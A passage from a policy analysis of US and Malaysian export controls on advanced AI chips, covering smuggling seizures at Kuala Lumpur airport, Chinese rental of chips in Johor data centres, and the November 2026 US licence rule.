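| Import | No | The seller, and customs if the declaration is false |
| Installation | No | Visiting officials, the landlord |
| Sale inside Malaysia | No | The two companies |
| Rental to a foreign customer over the internet | No | The operator |
| Export, including to Singapore | Yes | MITI if the exporter files, otherwise customs |
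| Change of planes in a free zone | Yes | MITI if someone files, otherwise customs |

Since 19 November 2026, the seller in the first row has needed a US licence. Malaysia still requires its own permit only when the chips leave the country. The system depends on exporters declaring their shipments truthfully or officers inspecting the right ones.

### Police and customs investigations

Malaysia first investigated the servers in Singapore's fraud case. In March 2025, the government said it had found no evidence that advanced Nvidia chips had entered the country in them. That year it also looked into reports that a Chinese company in Malaysia was using servers with Nvidia chips to develop AI, and found no evidence of illicit trade, according to The Straits Times. This finding does not rule out such use, because a Chinese company that uses chips inside Malaysia may not be breaking any export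 law.

Police opened a broader investigation in April 2025, after American allegations that people were buying chips illicitly and diverting them through Malaysia, to find out whether smugglers were using the country as a transit hub and whether local companies were acting as fronts. Home Minister Saifuddin Nasution Ismail described the investigation on 14 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). MITI leads a task force that also includes customs, the central bank, the tax authority and the communications regulator. Including the central bank and tax authority makes sense because a front company's payments may be easier to trace than its servers.

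After 19 months Saifuddin reported progress but no conclusions, and he called the case very complex. One difficulty is probably that police are investigating under the Strategic Trade Act, but the directive did not take effect until July 2025. An exporter who sent H100s to China in May 2025 had to notify MITI only if section 12 applied without the directive, so police would need evidence of a weapons link, or the chips would have to meet an entry on the Strategic Items List. The surge in Malaysia's GPU imports in early 2025 also came before the permit. If some of those chips left again within weeks, the people who moved them may have broken American law and Malaysian customs law without breaking the Strategic Trade Act.

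On 5 June 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 72 servers worth RM52.9 million in the free zone at Kuala Lumpur International Airport. The paperwork described them as "computer components" and listed Malaysia as a transit point to another Asian country. According to The Star's *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil* (2026), the servers had passed through the zone without the necessary permits.

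On 15 October officers found another 30 servers in the same zone, worth RM49.5 million (about US$12 million) and this time labelled as electronic components. Aspalila Ag Tuah, the airport's customs director, said the owners had used Malaysia to avoid restrictions on the way to the goods' next destination, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). Customs suspects the same network was behind both shipments. It called in a Malaysian company that had handled each shipment to assist the investigation, and announced no charges in either case.

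| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 72 | 30 |
| Total value | RM52.9 million | RM49.5 million |
| Value per server | RM735,000 | RM1.65 million |
| Description on the paperwork | Computer components | Electronic components |

The October servers were worth more than twice as much each, perhaps because they held newer chips. Officials have not named the chips' maker, the buyer, or the country the shipment came from, according to *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026). They have not named the destination either, but it is reasonable to infer that it was China, because people sending such servers there have the most reason to hide them.

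Aspalila also linked at least five cases to the network, with seizures worth more than RM100 million in all. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* converts that to US$25 million. The two shipments described above, both at one airport, account for nearly all the known value. They add up to RM102.4 million, so if both are among the five cases, the other three were either very small or missing from her total.

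The linked seizures are also small compared with the suspected trade, equalling less than 1% of the US$3.2 billion gap that Juniewicz found between Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade for 2024 and 2025. The seizures and the trade records cover different periods, and innocent re-sales may account for part of the gap. But even if smuggling explained only a tenth of it, the seizures would equal only about 8% of the smuggled value.

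In both cases customs officials said that re-exporting the servers required a permit, and neither announcement mentioned weapons of mass destruction. Customs therefore seems to apply the broad reading, in which the chip's specifications are enough to require a permit. A defendant could challenge that reading, but prosecutors can more easily bring a charge of falsely describing the shipment, because they don't have to prove what the final buyer meant to do with the servers. A case against an exporter who described the servers accurately but failed to get a permit would be a better test of section 12, though such a case is unlikely to involve smugglers, who have reason to hide what they ship.

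On 19 November 2026, Sim Tze Tzin, the deputy trade minister, promised Parliament a further review. He said local authorities would find out whether companies had re-exported chips they had brought into or through Malaysia, and whether the shipments complied with local law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Malaysia could find that chips reached China and still conclude that their exporters had complied with the Strategic Trade Act, particularly for shipments before July 2025.

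### The request for a list of importers

On 1 December 2026 Johari Ghani, who succeeded Tengku Zafrul as trade minister, told Parliament that Malaysia wanted the United States to name the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. He asked how Washington expected Malaysia to enforce its rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Regulators and customs lacked complete records of Nvidia's data-centre customers in the country. With a list of importers, the government could track shipments in a public registry and check that the chips had not been sent elsewhere.

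More than 20 months after Tengku Zafrul said Washington wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment, his successor admitted that he could not say who the importers were.

It is also a little surprising, because every import should have a customs declaration naming a company. But the declaration probably does not identify the chips. Broad customs codes can put an AI server in the same category as an ordinary one, and the importer may be a freight agent or a trading company that sells the machine on. Officials could search the declarations for large, expensive consignments from known server makers, but they would still have to find out who ended up with each machine.

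Washington may not have a complete list to give. Until the November 2026 rule, sellers could generally send AI chips to Malaysia without a licence, so BIS did not routinely collect the buyers' names and had to ask Nvidia about its sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which sell to their own customers. A full list for shipments before 19 November 2026 would therefore have to combine the records of Nvidia, Supermicro, Dell, Aivres and others. For later shipments, BIS should have the names in its licence applications, so it could share them much more easily.

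Malaysia could also collect much of the information itself. It could write again to the data-centre operators it had just warned about Megaspeed and ask for the model, quantity and serial number of every AI chip in their buildings. It could also require importers to register chips on arrival, and compare that register with the forms exporters file. Operators might object to making these details public, but the government could keep the register private.

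The Malaysian government has a commercial reason to prefer an American list. Registration at the border would burden the investors it has worked hard to attract, many of whom chose Malaysia because importing chips there was easy. An American list would put most of the work on American agencies and companies. But it would go out of date as soon as an importer sold a server to another buyer in Malaysia, and only Malaysian inspectors or reporting rules could track those sales.

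### A real gap or a reassurance to Washington

The permit closed a gap. Before July 2025, a freight forwarder could move H100s through the Kuala Lumpur free zone without a permit if the paperwork was accurate, the chips were not on the Strategic Items List and nobody had grounds to suspect a weapons link. US prosecutors described a route of that kind in August 2025, when they charged two Chinese nationals with sending tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China from a company in El Monte, California. The shipments allegedly went through freight companies in Malaysia and Singapore, The Straits Times reports. Malaysia now claims the power to stop such shipments on its own authority, and its customs officers have cited missing permits when seizing servers.

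The permit's contribution to those seizures is less clear. A false declaration was already a reason to detain the goods, and Juniewicz's trade figures suggest that smugglers were probably hiding servers before the permit existed. The best evidence would be the number of forms that exporters file and the number of permits that MITI grants and refuses. Many forms would suggest that legitimate traders had accepted the system, and refusals would show that MITI was stopping sales that customs would otherwise have let through.

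The case that the permit was mainly for Washington's benefit rests on its timing and wording. MITI issued it while the United States was drafting restrictions on chip exports to Malaysia and negotiating over tariffs. The ministry's statement refers repeatedly to US chips and warns companies to respect the international obligations that apply to them or risk "secondary sanctions", meaning penalties from another government for dealing with its targets. In December 2026, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told Parliament that Malaysia would enforce its export laws to protect semiconductor trade with the United States worth RM233 billion, The News International reports.

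The permit also placed few demands on the data-centre industry. On the day of the announcement, Stephen Innes of the investment firm SPI Asset Management told Bernama that it would not directly hinder Malaysia's AI and data-centre expansion, though companies would have to watch their sourcing and disclosure more carefully. He was right, because a data centre that keeps its chips does not need the permit. But the permit covers only exports, so it is weak against a company that openly imports thousands of servers, installs some and secretly sends the rest abroad. American officials suspect Megaspeed of something similar, and the permit does not show them how many servers should still be in Johor.

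The permit can be useful even if Malaysia introduced it to please Washington, and the two seizures are more than the country could show in 2025. But MITI did only the easiest part of the job. Adding the chips to the Strategic Items List would give customs a stronger case in court, and registering them on arrival would let customs notice when they go missing.

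## Chinese companies renting chips in Malaysian and Singaporean data centres

A Chinese company that cannot import Nvidia's best chips can rent time on them in Johor. The servers stay in the building the importer declared. The customer sends data and instructions to the servers, trains or runs a model on them, and downloads the results. American law firms generally treated this as legal before the November 2026 rule, but BIS now argues that exporters already needed licences for some of the chips.

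A model trained on rented chips abroad is easy to take home. It is a file of numbers called weights, and a trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training data can be much bulkier. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives holding 80 terabytes of training data, to train a model on about 300 rented servers. Uploading that much over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take 74 days. The Malaysian government looked for illicit trade in what was probably this case and found none, as one would expect if the engineers' company had only rented the servers.

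### Who owns the chips and who knows their use

A rental usually involves at least three companies. One owns the building and leases out space and power. A cloud provider buys the servers, installs them there and rents them out, sometimes hiring another company to operate them. The customer is often a Singaporean or Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company. In the Megaspeed deals, for example, YTL owned a data centre in Johor, Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips there, and Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex signed agreements for computing power.

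US law encourages this division, because a Chinese-owned company needs a licence to buy the chips but not to own the building.

| Party | What it normally knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia or the server maker | The buyer, the chips and the declared site | Who rents the chips later |
| Building owner | Its tenant and the power the tenant draws | The tenant's customers |
| Cloud provider | Who signs and pays, and which servers they use | What the customer is training, and for whom |
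| Chinese customer | The data, the purpose and the finished model | Whether the provider obtained the chips lawfully |
| Malaysian government | The site, the investor and the power supply | The end users |

Teoh reports that Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users. Even a conscientious cloud provider may know little about what its customers do. A large customer can rent whole servers and install its own software, so the provider can only observe electricity use and network traffic. If thousands of chips run at full power for weeks, someone is probably training a model, but the provider can't tell from this whether the model will translate product listings or help hackers.

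### How much Chinese companies rent

People in the industry told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 GW of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. That would be about 700 MW, but it could include capacity used for video storage, online shopping and ordinary business software, none of which needs an advanced chip. It could also include capacity used by Western companies with customers in China.

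If half of the estimated 700 MW powers advanced chips, the share that CSIS projected for Malaysia as a whole in 2027, it could run roughly 250,000 H100s at the power densities used earlier for a Johor campus. Alternatively, it could run about 194,000 GB300s, with the computing power of 735,000 H100s. Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, so renting in Malaysia alone could matter about as much as smuggling. If only a tenth of the 700 MW powers advanced chips, the range falls to between 50,000 and 147,000 H100-equivalents.

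CSIS expected ByteDance to lease 628 MW of data centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. That is nearly as much as the whole Chinese share today, which makes the industry estimate more believable. But the figure covers only building space and power, and ByteDance could fill the buildings with ordinary servers.

The Alibaba contracts are better evidence of demand for advanced chips, because they specify Blackwell systems. Apex's two deposits in March 2025 covered a total of 1,055 systems, or about 76,000 chips at 72 per system. Megaspeed's records do not show how many of these it delivered. Chinese companies almost certainly want such chips for training as well as for running finished models. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, says these companies use data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand to train AI models.

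Nvidia itself limits some of this business. According to Teoh, it requires its cloud partners, including YTL, to provide some information about their customers and to keep Chinese business to no more than 49% of the services they offer. This is company policy and does not apply to every data centre in Malaysia. The 49% cap is close to the estimate of about half, which might mean that partners fill their Chinese allowance. It could also be a coincidence, since many data halls in the country have no Nvidia partner.

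The limit is also weaker than it sounds, because it caps the share of capacity rented to Chinese customers, not the amount. A partner with 20 MW could rent them 9.8 MW, and one that expanded to 200 MW could rent them 98 MW. One customer could take the entire Chinese share and use it for a single training run. The limit's effect also depends heavily on whether Nvidia counts a customer like Apex, which is registered in Singapore, as Chinese.

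The estimate of half covers only Malaysia. Singapore also has some Chinese-owned capacity, but for rentals, Chinese companies probably use the country more to set up subsidiaries and sign contracts, because Johor has more room for the machines.

### The rules on renting before November 2026

In its first guidance on cloud computing, a 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that a company supplying computing power is not the exporter of the data its customers produce with it. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law-firm alert, describes the opinion more broadly, as putting the supply of computing power outside US export rules. It adds that BIS reaffirmed its position in 2014.

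Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) is more cautious. It says the 2014 opinion was about software that customers use online without downloading it, and that BIS based these opinions on particular facts and never intended them as a complete set of rules for the cloud. But it agrees that, after the 2022 chip controls, Chinese companies could generally still remotely use GPUs located in the United States and in countries where the chips needed no licence.

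The January 2025 rule would generally have kept Chinese companies from renting validated end users' chips for training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security also planned to control exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models (those with unpublished weights). A Chinese company might therefore have needed a licence to bring a model it had trained abroad back to China.

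One large rental could have reached 10²⁶ operations. Speedmatrix's largest order of H200s was for about 18,000 chips. An H200 is rated at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the same as an H100. If the customer achieved 40% of that speed, a plausible rate for a big training run, the run would take:

10²⁶ ÷ (18,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 14 million seconds, or about 163 days

BIS abandoned enforcement of the rule in May 2025, but on the same day it warned companies about chip rentals. Its policy statement said that an exporter might need a licence to supply a foreign cloud company if the exporter knew that the company would train AI models for a Chinese customer and that the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This made some rentals risky for everyone in the supply chain, but implied that rentals for ordinary commercial AI were still allowed.

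BIS could also control remote access by attaching conditions to export licences. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 allowed some chip exports to China under licence and required the recipient to screen its customers and keep out unauthorised remote users. BIS can impose such conditions only when it issues a licence, and exports to Malaysia and Singapore generally did not need one.

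### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS direct power over remote access, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. An earlier version had stalled in the Senate. In March the bill was awaiting action by the Senate's banking committee, according to Latham & Watkins.

The bill would let BIS require a licence when a foreign person uses a US-controlled item remotely over a network, if the Commerce Secretary finds that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. BIS would still have to decide which items, customers and uses to control. A Senate version refers specifically to training models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking or surveillance that undermines human rights.

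*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that BIS, without waiting for the bill, controlled the hardware in its November 2026 rule. The rule requires a licence to supply chips to data centres that will provide Chinese companies with computing power above a threshold. The bill would reach further. If a Chinese company rents a server in Virginia, the chip has not been exported, so an export control probably does not cover the rental, but a control on remote access could.

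### The guidance of 31 May 2026

A drafting accident had meanwhile made the older rule on sales to Chinese-owned companies unclear. BIS introduced that licence requirement in 2023, then moved the part covering the most powerful chips into the worldwide licensing system of the January 2025 rule. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide system, exporters asked whether it had stopped enforcing the older requirement too. If so, the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company could have bought Blackwells instead of renting them.

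BIS answered a year later, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China had needed a licence all along, wherever they were. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) puts the possible gap at 18 months and cites a Bloomberg report that Trump officials disputed whether a gap had ever existed. Counting from BIS's announcement in May 2025, the gap would have lasted just over 12 months.

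BIS added that, until further notice, "bona fide operators" of data centres did not have to stop using or servicing their existing chips because of the guidance. This meant Malaysian operators did not have to shut down halls immediately. But *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) points out that BIS did not define the term. An operator that had knowingly bought servers for a Chinese customer could not be sure it qualified.

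Rosenbaum and Levitt also report that on 12 May the audit office GAO found that BIS's decision not to enforce the January 2025 rule was itself a rule. The decision therefore could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress. Taken literally, this meant that the worldwide licence requirement might still have applied to every AI chip sent to Malaysia or Singapore. Rosenbaum and Levitt expected little practical effect, since GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything, but the finding gave companies another reason to doubt that their past purchases were safe.

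### Whether some rentals already needed licences

The dispute over past rentals depends largely on what the word "for" means. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November 2026 rule, describes the new control on data centres as "a logical extension of existing controls". It states that exporters already needed a licence to supply advanced chips "for" companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. If a chip in a Malaysian provider's server can be "for" the Chinese company that rents it, some past exports may have been illegal even though the chips never left Johor.

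Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past data-centre projects "significant but contestable". Wiley goes further, saying US export controls did not stop data centres from offering remote access before the rule.

BIS's reading is more persuasive for some deals than for others. Suppose a Malaysian provider buys 1,000 servers, advertises them, and six months later rents 200 to a company in Hangzhou. When the servers left the factory, nobody knew that this company would rent them, so it is hard to argue that the exporter supplied them for it. An ordinary rental like this also fits the 2009 opinion well.

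BIS would have a much better argument if the Hangzhou company chose the servers before the provider ordered them, deposited their full price and reserved all of them for three years. The provider would formally own the servers, but it would have bought them to meet one customer's order. The 2009 opinion would also help the provider less, because it concerned the supply of computing power and the export of data, not the purchase of the machines. Alibaba's agreements with Megaspeed look more like this, though Alibaba's deposits were refundable.

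Even in the second example, BIS would have to explain its earlier statements on remote access. In 2023 it asked for comments on whether to regulate such access, which suggests it did not think the existing rules already covered the main cases. Its policy statement of May 2025 covered training for weapons and military intelligence, not training for Chinese companies in general. Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act also spoke as if BIS had no power over remote access. Senator Dave McCormick, one of the Act's sponsors, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model remotely on American chips, according to Latham & Watkins.

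McCormick's statement is not conclusive, because a senator arguing for a bill has reason to stress the gap it would fill. BIS could also accept that it had no power over the rental itself and still claim control over the export of the chip. But if BIS's reading were obvious, specialist lawyers would have been advising clients before November 2026 to get licences for these deals.

Whether the original purchase was lawful still matters for companies that have stopped renting to Chinese customers, because ending a contract does not make an illegal purchase legal. For rentals still running, BIS gave data centres 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat works even if the original purchase was lawful, since an operator that wants newer chips will need BIS's approval anyway, and BIS may have chosen it for that reason.

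### The case for stopping rentals

If the controls are meant to limit China's AI capabilities, the chips' location matters little. A model trained on rented chips in Johor works just as well in Beijing as one trained on smuggled servers. BIS argues that large amounts of rented computing power can be used to train models for cyber-espionage, disinformation and weapons development. The Commerce Department would be very unlikely to let a Chinese military laboratory import a cluster, so it makes little sense to let a company that might work with such a laboratory use the same cluster remotely.

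Renting may be a better way than smuggling for a Chinese developer to get computing power. The developer can use thousands of new chips in one building, with fast links between them and technicians on site, while a smuggler may deliver irregular batches of servers that the buyer cannot openly send back for repair. Renting also avoids the risk that customs will seize the equipment.

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November 2026 rule as closing loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). BIS (2026) similarly argued that remote computing should not let companies get around controls on physical shipments. This reasoning is strong for large training runs but weaker for a Chinese retailer that rents a few servers to answer customers' questions.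 BIS itself exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

### The case for allowing them

Supporters of renting can reply that a chip in Johor is much easier to control than one in Shanghai. Its location and landlord are known, its electricity use is metered, and inspectors can visit it. If relations with China worsen, the provider can end the customer's access the same day. A smuggled server may keep working for years in a place American officials cannot enter.

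A ban on rentals might also increase smuggling. A Chinese company that can rent chips lawfully has less reason to pay a smuggler's markup. If the rentals end, some of that demand will probably move to smugglers or to Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, and neither outcome would give Washington the control over Chinese AI that it wants. Nobody knows how much demand would move, and some Chinese developers might train smaller models instead.

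Renting also earns money for Nvidia, and often for an American server maker, when a Malaysian provider buys Nvidia servers to serve Chinese customers. It keeps Chinese developers writing software for American chips, too. But Nvidia also gets paid for chips that smugglers later divert, so the revenue is a reason to allow more sales of any kind and only a weak reason to prefer renting. It is an even weaker reason when chips are scarce, because Nvidia could sell the same servers to someone else.

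The best argument for letting Chinese companies rent chips is that rented chips are easier to track. But three governments did not publicly account for Megaspeed's servers, even though the sites and landlords were known. A rule requiring providers to report their large customers and the chips each one uses would make the argument much stronger.

The power to cut off access is also useful only if someone uses it in time, because the customer keeps any model it has already downloaded. The training run in the earlier example would take a little over five months, while BIS took 17 months to blacklist Megaspeed after its agents visited the company.

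## The November 2026 licence rule and its reception in the two countries

Since 19 November 2026, anyone sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil has needed a US licence, unless the chips are for an American company. The rule also requires a licence for chips going to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than the computing power of about 760 H100s. Singapore responded by asking for continued access for legitimate businesses. Malaysia told its data centres to comply, but its prime minister rejected limits on investors from countries other than the United States.

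### From May 2025 to the new rule

When BIS dropped the caps in May 2025, it said only that a replacement would come "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to rescind rule on export controls for AI chips*. The draft that Bloomberg described that July was much narrower than the caps and never took effect. It covered Malaysia and Thailand, and for a few months it would have let companies from the United States and a few dozen friendly countries keep shipping chips there without a licence.

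The United States also sought Malaysia's help through trade talks. In the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which the two countries signed in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, Malaysia agreed to align its export controls with American ones and to keep its companies from undermining them. This went much further than the permit Malaysia had introduced in July, which covered one class of goods. The agreement could take effect only after each government completed its own legal procedures. Miller Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* describes a wider shift in this period towards using export controls as a tool of foreign policy.

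The rule appeared on 16 November 2026, as President Trump left for Asia, and took effect on 19 November, the day he was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The Straits Times notes that Trump often threatens Beijing over technology before such meetings. It also points to domestic pressure on the Commerce Department after reports that it had knowingly ignored chip smuggling.

BIS announced that its rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen this happen. The announcement reads as if BIS wanted people to know who had written the rule, and it fits the public quarrel between the Treasury and Commerce secretaries over Megaspeed.

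### Licences for chips sent to five countries

The first part of the rule depends on where the chips are going. A licence is now necessary to export or re-export AI chips to any of the five countries, or to transfer them within one. A server that goes from California to Singapore and on to Johor therefore needs permission for each journey, and for any later sale within Malaysia. (The rule's text refers to "Super Intelligence" or "SI" chips, because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in US government documents.)

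Chips are exempt if the final recipient or user, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States. Microsoft can therefore install chips in a Johor data centre without a licence, even if a Malaysian company owns the building. Whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must file reports, which Stan says are monthly. BIS should learn from these reports how many chips American companies are placing in Malaysia, which it previously had no routine way of knowing.

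Companies from other allied countries do not get this exemption. A Japanese or British cloud company can buy any number of Nvidia chips for a data centre at home but needs a licence to install them in Malaysia. In this respect the final rule is stricter than the July 2025 draft, which would have given them a grace period of at least a few months.

Outside the five countries, BIS restored the licence requirement for the longer list it adopted in 2023, according to Morrison Foerster, and dropped the worldwide requirement of January 2025. India, Poland and Switzerland, which had shared Tier 2 with Malaysia and Singapore, are not among the five. The new rule therefore treats Malaysia and Singapore more strictly than many countries that had been in the same tier.

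The January 2025 rule would have applied to Singaporean companies even abroad, so they would have needed American approval for a large data centre in Japan. The new requirement depends on the chips' destination, so a Singaporean company can apparently buy chips for Japan freely. Most of the Nvidia revenue billed to Singapore should also be unaffected, because goods shipped directly from Taiwan to Texas do not enter any of the five countries.

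### The limit on computing power for Chinese companies

The second part of the rule applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. Suppliers need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo count in the same way. Using the TPP figures from the January 2025 caps:

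12,000,000 ÷ 15,831 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 GB300s

Two hundred GB300s fit in three racks and cost about US$15 million. That is little computing power for a company training large AI models. The four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives reportedly used about 300 servers. If each held eight H100s, they used more than three times the limit. The systems for which Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary agreed to pay deposits in March 2025 would be about 380 times the limit if they were GB300 systems.

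The limit is also far below the one BIS chose in January 2025, which would have restricted only training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more at validated end users. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier for a large run, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform that many operations. BIS has moved from restricting training for a few very large models to restricting most serious AI development by Chinese companies on rented chips.

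It is not entirely clear whose use counts towards the 12 million. BIS refers in one passage to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to access at a data centre. On that reading, ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would together put the data centre over the limit, though none would alone. The firm expects the counting method to be a major subject of public comments.

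#### Linked data centres

BIS adds up the computing power in "linked data centres", meaning sites on a network that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as one system. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's chips over several such sites. If a company rents 300 H100s to Chinese customers in each of three linked halls in Johor, each hall provides about 4.7 million TPP, but the company needs a licence because the total is 14.2 million.

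If the halls are truly separate, each apparently gets its own allowance. Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects could then offer Chinese customers the equivalent of about 89,000 H100s without a licence. Chips spread across so many sites would be of little use for training one large model, which needs fast connections between chips, but much more useful for running finished models, because a company can answer different users' questions in different buildings. The limit is therefore likely to hurt Chinese AI developers more than Chinese companies that only use AI.

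#### Changes of customer

BIS has long accepted that renting out computing power is not an export, so the new rule instead treats a new use of the chip as an in-country transfer. A Malaysian operator that bought H100s in 2024, when it needed no licence, will therefore need an American licence to serve a large Chinese customer it signs in 2027. This applies even if the operator bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

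The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing but not abandoned it. Customers from most countries can still rent chips freely, and so can Chinese companies below the limit. Chinese companies can apparently also still rent chips inside the United States.

The control also covers American-made chips built into foreign products. Foreign goods are normally exempt from US export rules if controlled American parts make up a small enough share of their value. Morrison Foerster says companies cannot rely on that exemption here if anyone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use.

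#### What an operator has to find out

Suppliers and data centres must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. This duty is wider than the licence requirement, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) explains. If a Chinese shareholder owns 30% of a Singaporean customer, the data centre must investigate that stake, but the customer counts towards the limit only if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China.

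Deliberate ignorance is a poor defence, because US export law treats being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it. An operator that rents 2,000 GB300s to a month-old Singaporean company with an Alibaba email address would struggle to claim ignorance. For many Malaysian operators, the rule will create their first legal duty to ask who their end users are.

The exemption for recommendation systems could matter a lot for ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on them. But an operator may find it hard to tell whether a customer is ranking videos or training a chatbot. The exemption will probably work best for customers who let the operator see what they run.

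### Deadlines in January and February 2027

The rule is an "interim final rule", which means it took effect before the public could comment. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. Shipments already on their way had a 30-day grace period if they met certain conditions.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS normally has up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President. An operator that applied on the first day could still be waiting for a decision at the deadline, and one that waited to see whether public comments changed the rule would have only four weeks left before it.

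BIS says it will review these applications case by case. This is much more lenient than the presumption of denial for exports to China, so some Chinese customers may stay. A carmaker that uses rented chips to improve its satellite navigation has a better chance of approval than a company with military contracts. But BIS has given operators little basis for predicting its decisions, and a customer choosing where to train its next model may not wait for one.

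### What remains of the January 2025 rule

BIS formally removed most of the framework, including the country caps and the control on model weights. A Chinese company that trains a model within the new limit can take the weights to China without the licence it might have needed under the old rule.

Two parts survive, according to Morrison Foerster. One exempts companies that develop, manufacture or store chips, which should let Malaysian factories keep assembling servers for foreign customers. The other applies US rules worldwide to AI chips made abroad with American technology, and the new licence requirement depends on it.

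BIS also tightened a separate rule on chip factories. When a company orders an advanced processor, the factory must presume that the processor is a controlled AI chip unless the designer is on an approved list or the factory can show otherwise. BIS has now reduced the ways a factory can do so for designers in countries subject to the AI chip licence requirement. The change received little attention in Malaysia and Singapore, but it could slow a Penang start-up that wants a Taiwanese factory to make an advanced processor designed for uses other than AI. Malaysia's plan to develop its own chip industry depends on such companies.

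### Which rule is stricter

| | January 2025 rule, never enforced | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs permission | Buyers worldwide, with exceptions for Tier 1 companies and small orders | Buyers in the five countries and on the older restricted list, except American companies in the five |
| Numerical cap on chips | 790 million TPP per Tier 2 country for 2025–27, with separate limits for approved companies | None |
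| American cloud companies in Malaysia | Approval in advance, and at most 7% of their AI computing power in one country | No licence or limit, but monthly reports by suppliers |
| Small Malaysian or Singaporean buyers | Up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence | Apparently a licence for any covered chip |
| Remote use by Chinese companies | No training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more at validated end users, with some exceptions | Licence above 12 million TPP, except for recommendation systems |

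The row on small buyers is partly an inference. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed several licence exceptions created in January 2025 and names only the manufacturing one as surviving, so the small-order exception seems to be gone. If so, a Malaysian university that wants two servers has to apply for a licence, whereas under the old rule it would have needed only a certificate.

The new rule makes it easier for large American cloud companies to buy chips. Oracle, whose Malaysian plans would have put it far over the 7% limit, could have built as much as it liked under the new rule. But such companies face a much tighter limit on serving Chinese customers, because the exemption covers only the licence for the destination. An American operator in Johor needs a licence to give Alibaba 201 GB300s, just as a Malaysian one does.

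The comparison is less simple for Malaysian operators, but the new rule is stricter for most of them. The 100 MW campus in Johor described earlier has room for about 55,400 GB300s. Under the old cap, ordinary licences would have filled at most 24 MW of it, and the operator could have filled the rest only by becoming a validated end user. Under the new rule, BIS could license all 55,400 chips at once or refuse them all, and the operator would have no published allowance to rely on. A very large Malaysian company with good connections in Washington might prefer the new system, but a small one would probably prefer the old exception.

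The Malaysian operator loses most on Chinese business. Without a licence, it could rent only 200 of its GB300s, or 0.4% of the campus, to Chinese companies. Nvidia's policy lets its cloud partners sell up to 49% of their services to Chinese companies, so a partner could easily stay within Nvidia's limit while breaking American law. This may be why Nvidia quickly told customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

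Both comparisons are with a rule that nobody had to obey. The new rule is stricter for everyone in Malaysia than the rules in force until 18 November 2026, though it makes American companies' purchases only slightly more burdensome.

### Singapore asks for trusted access

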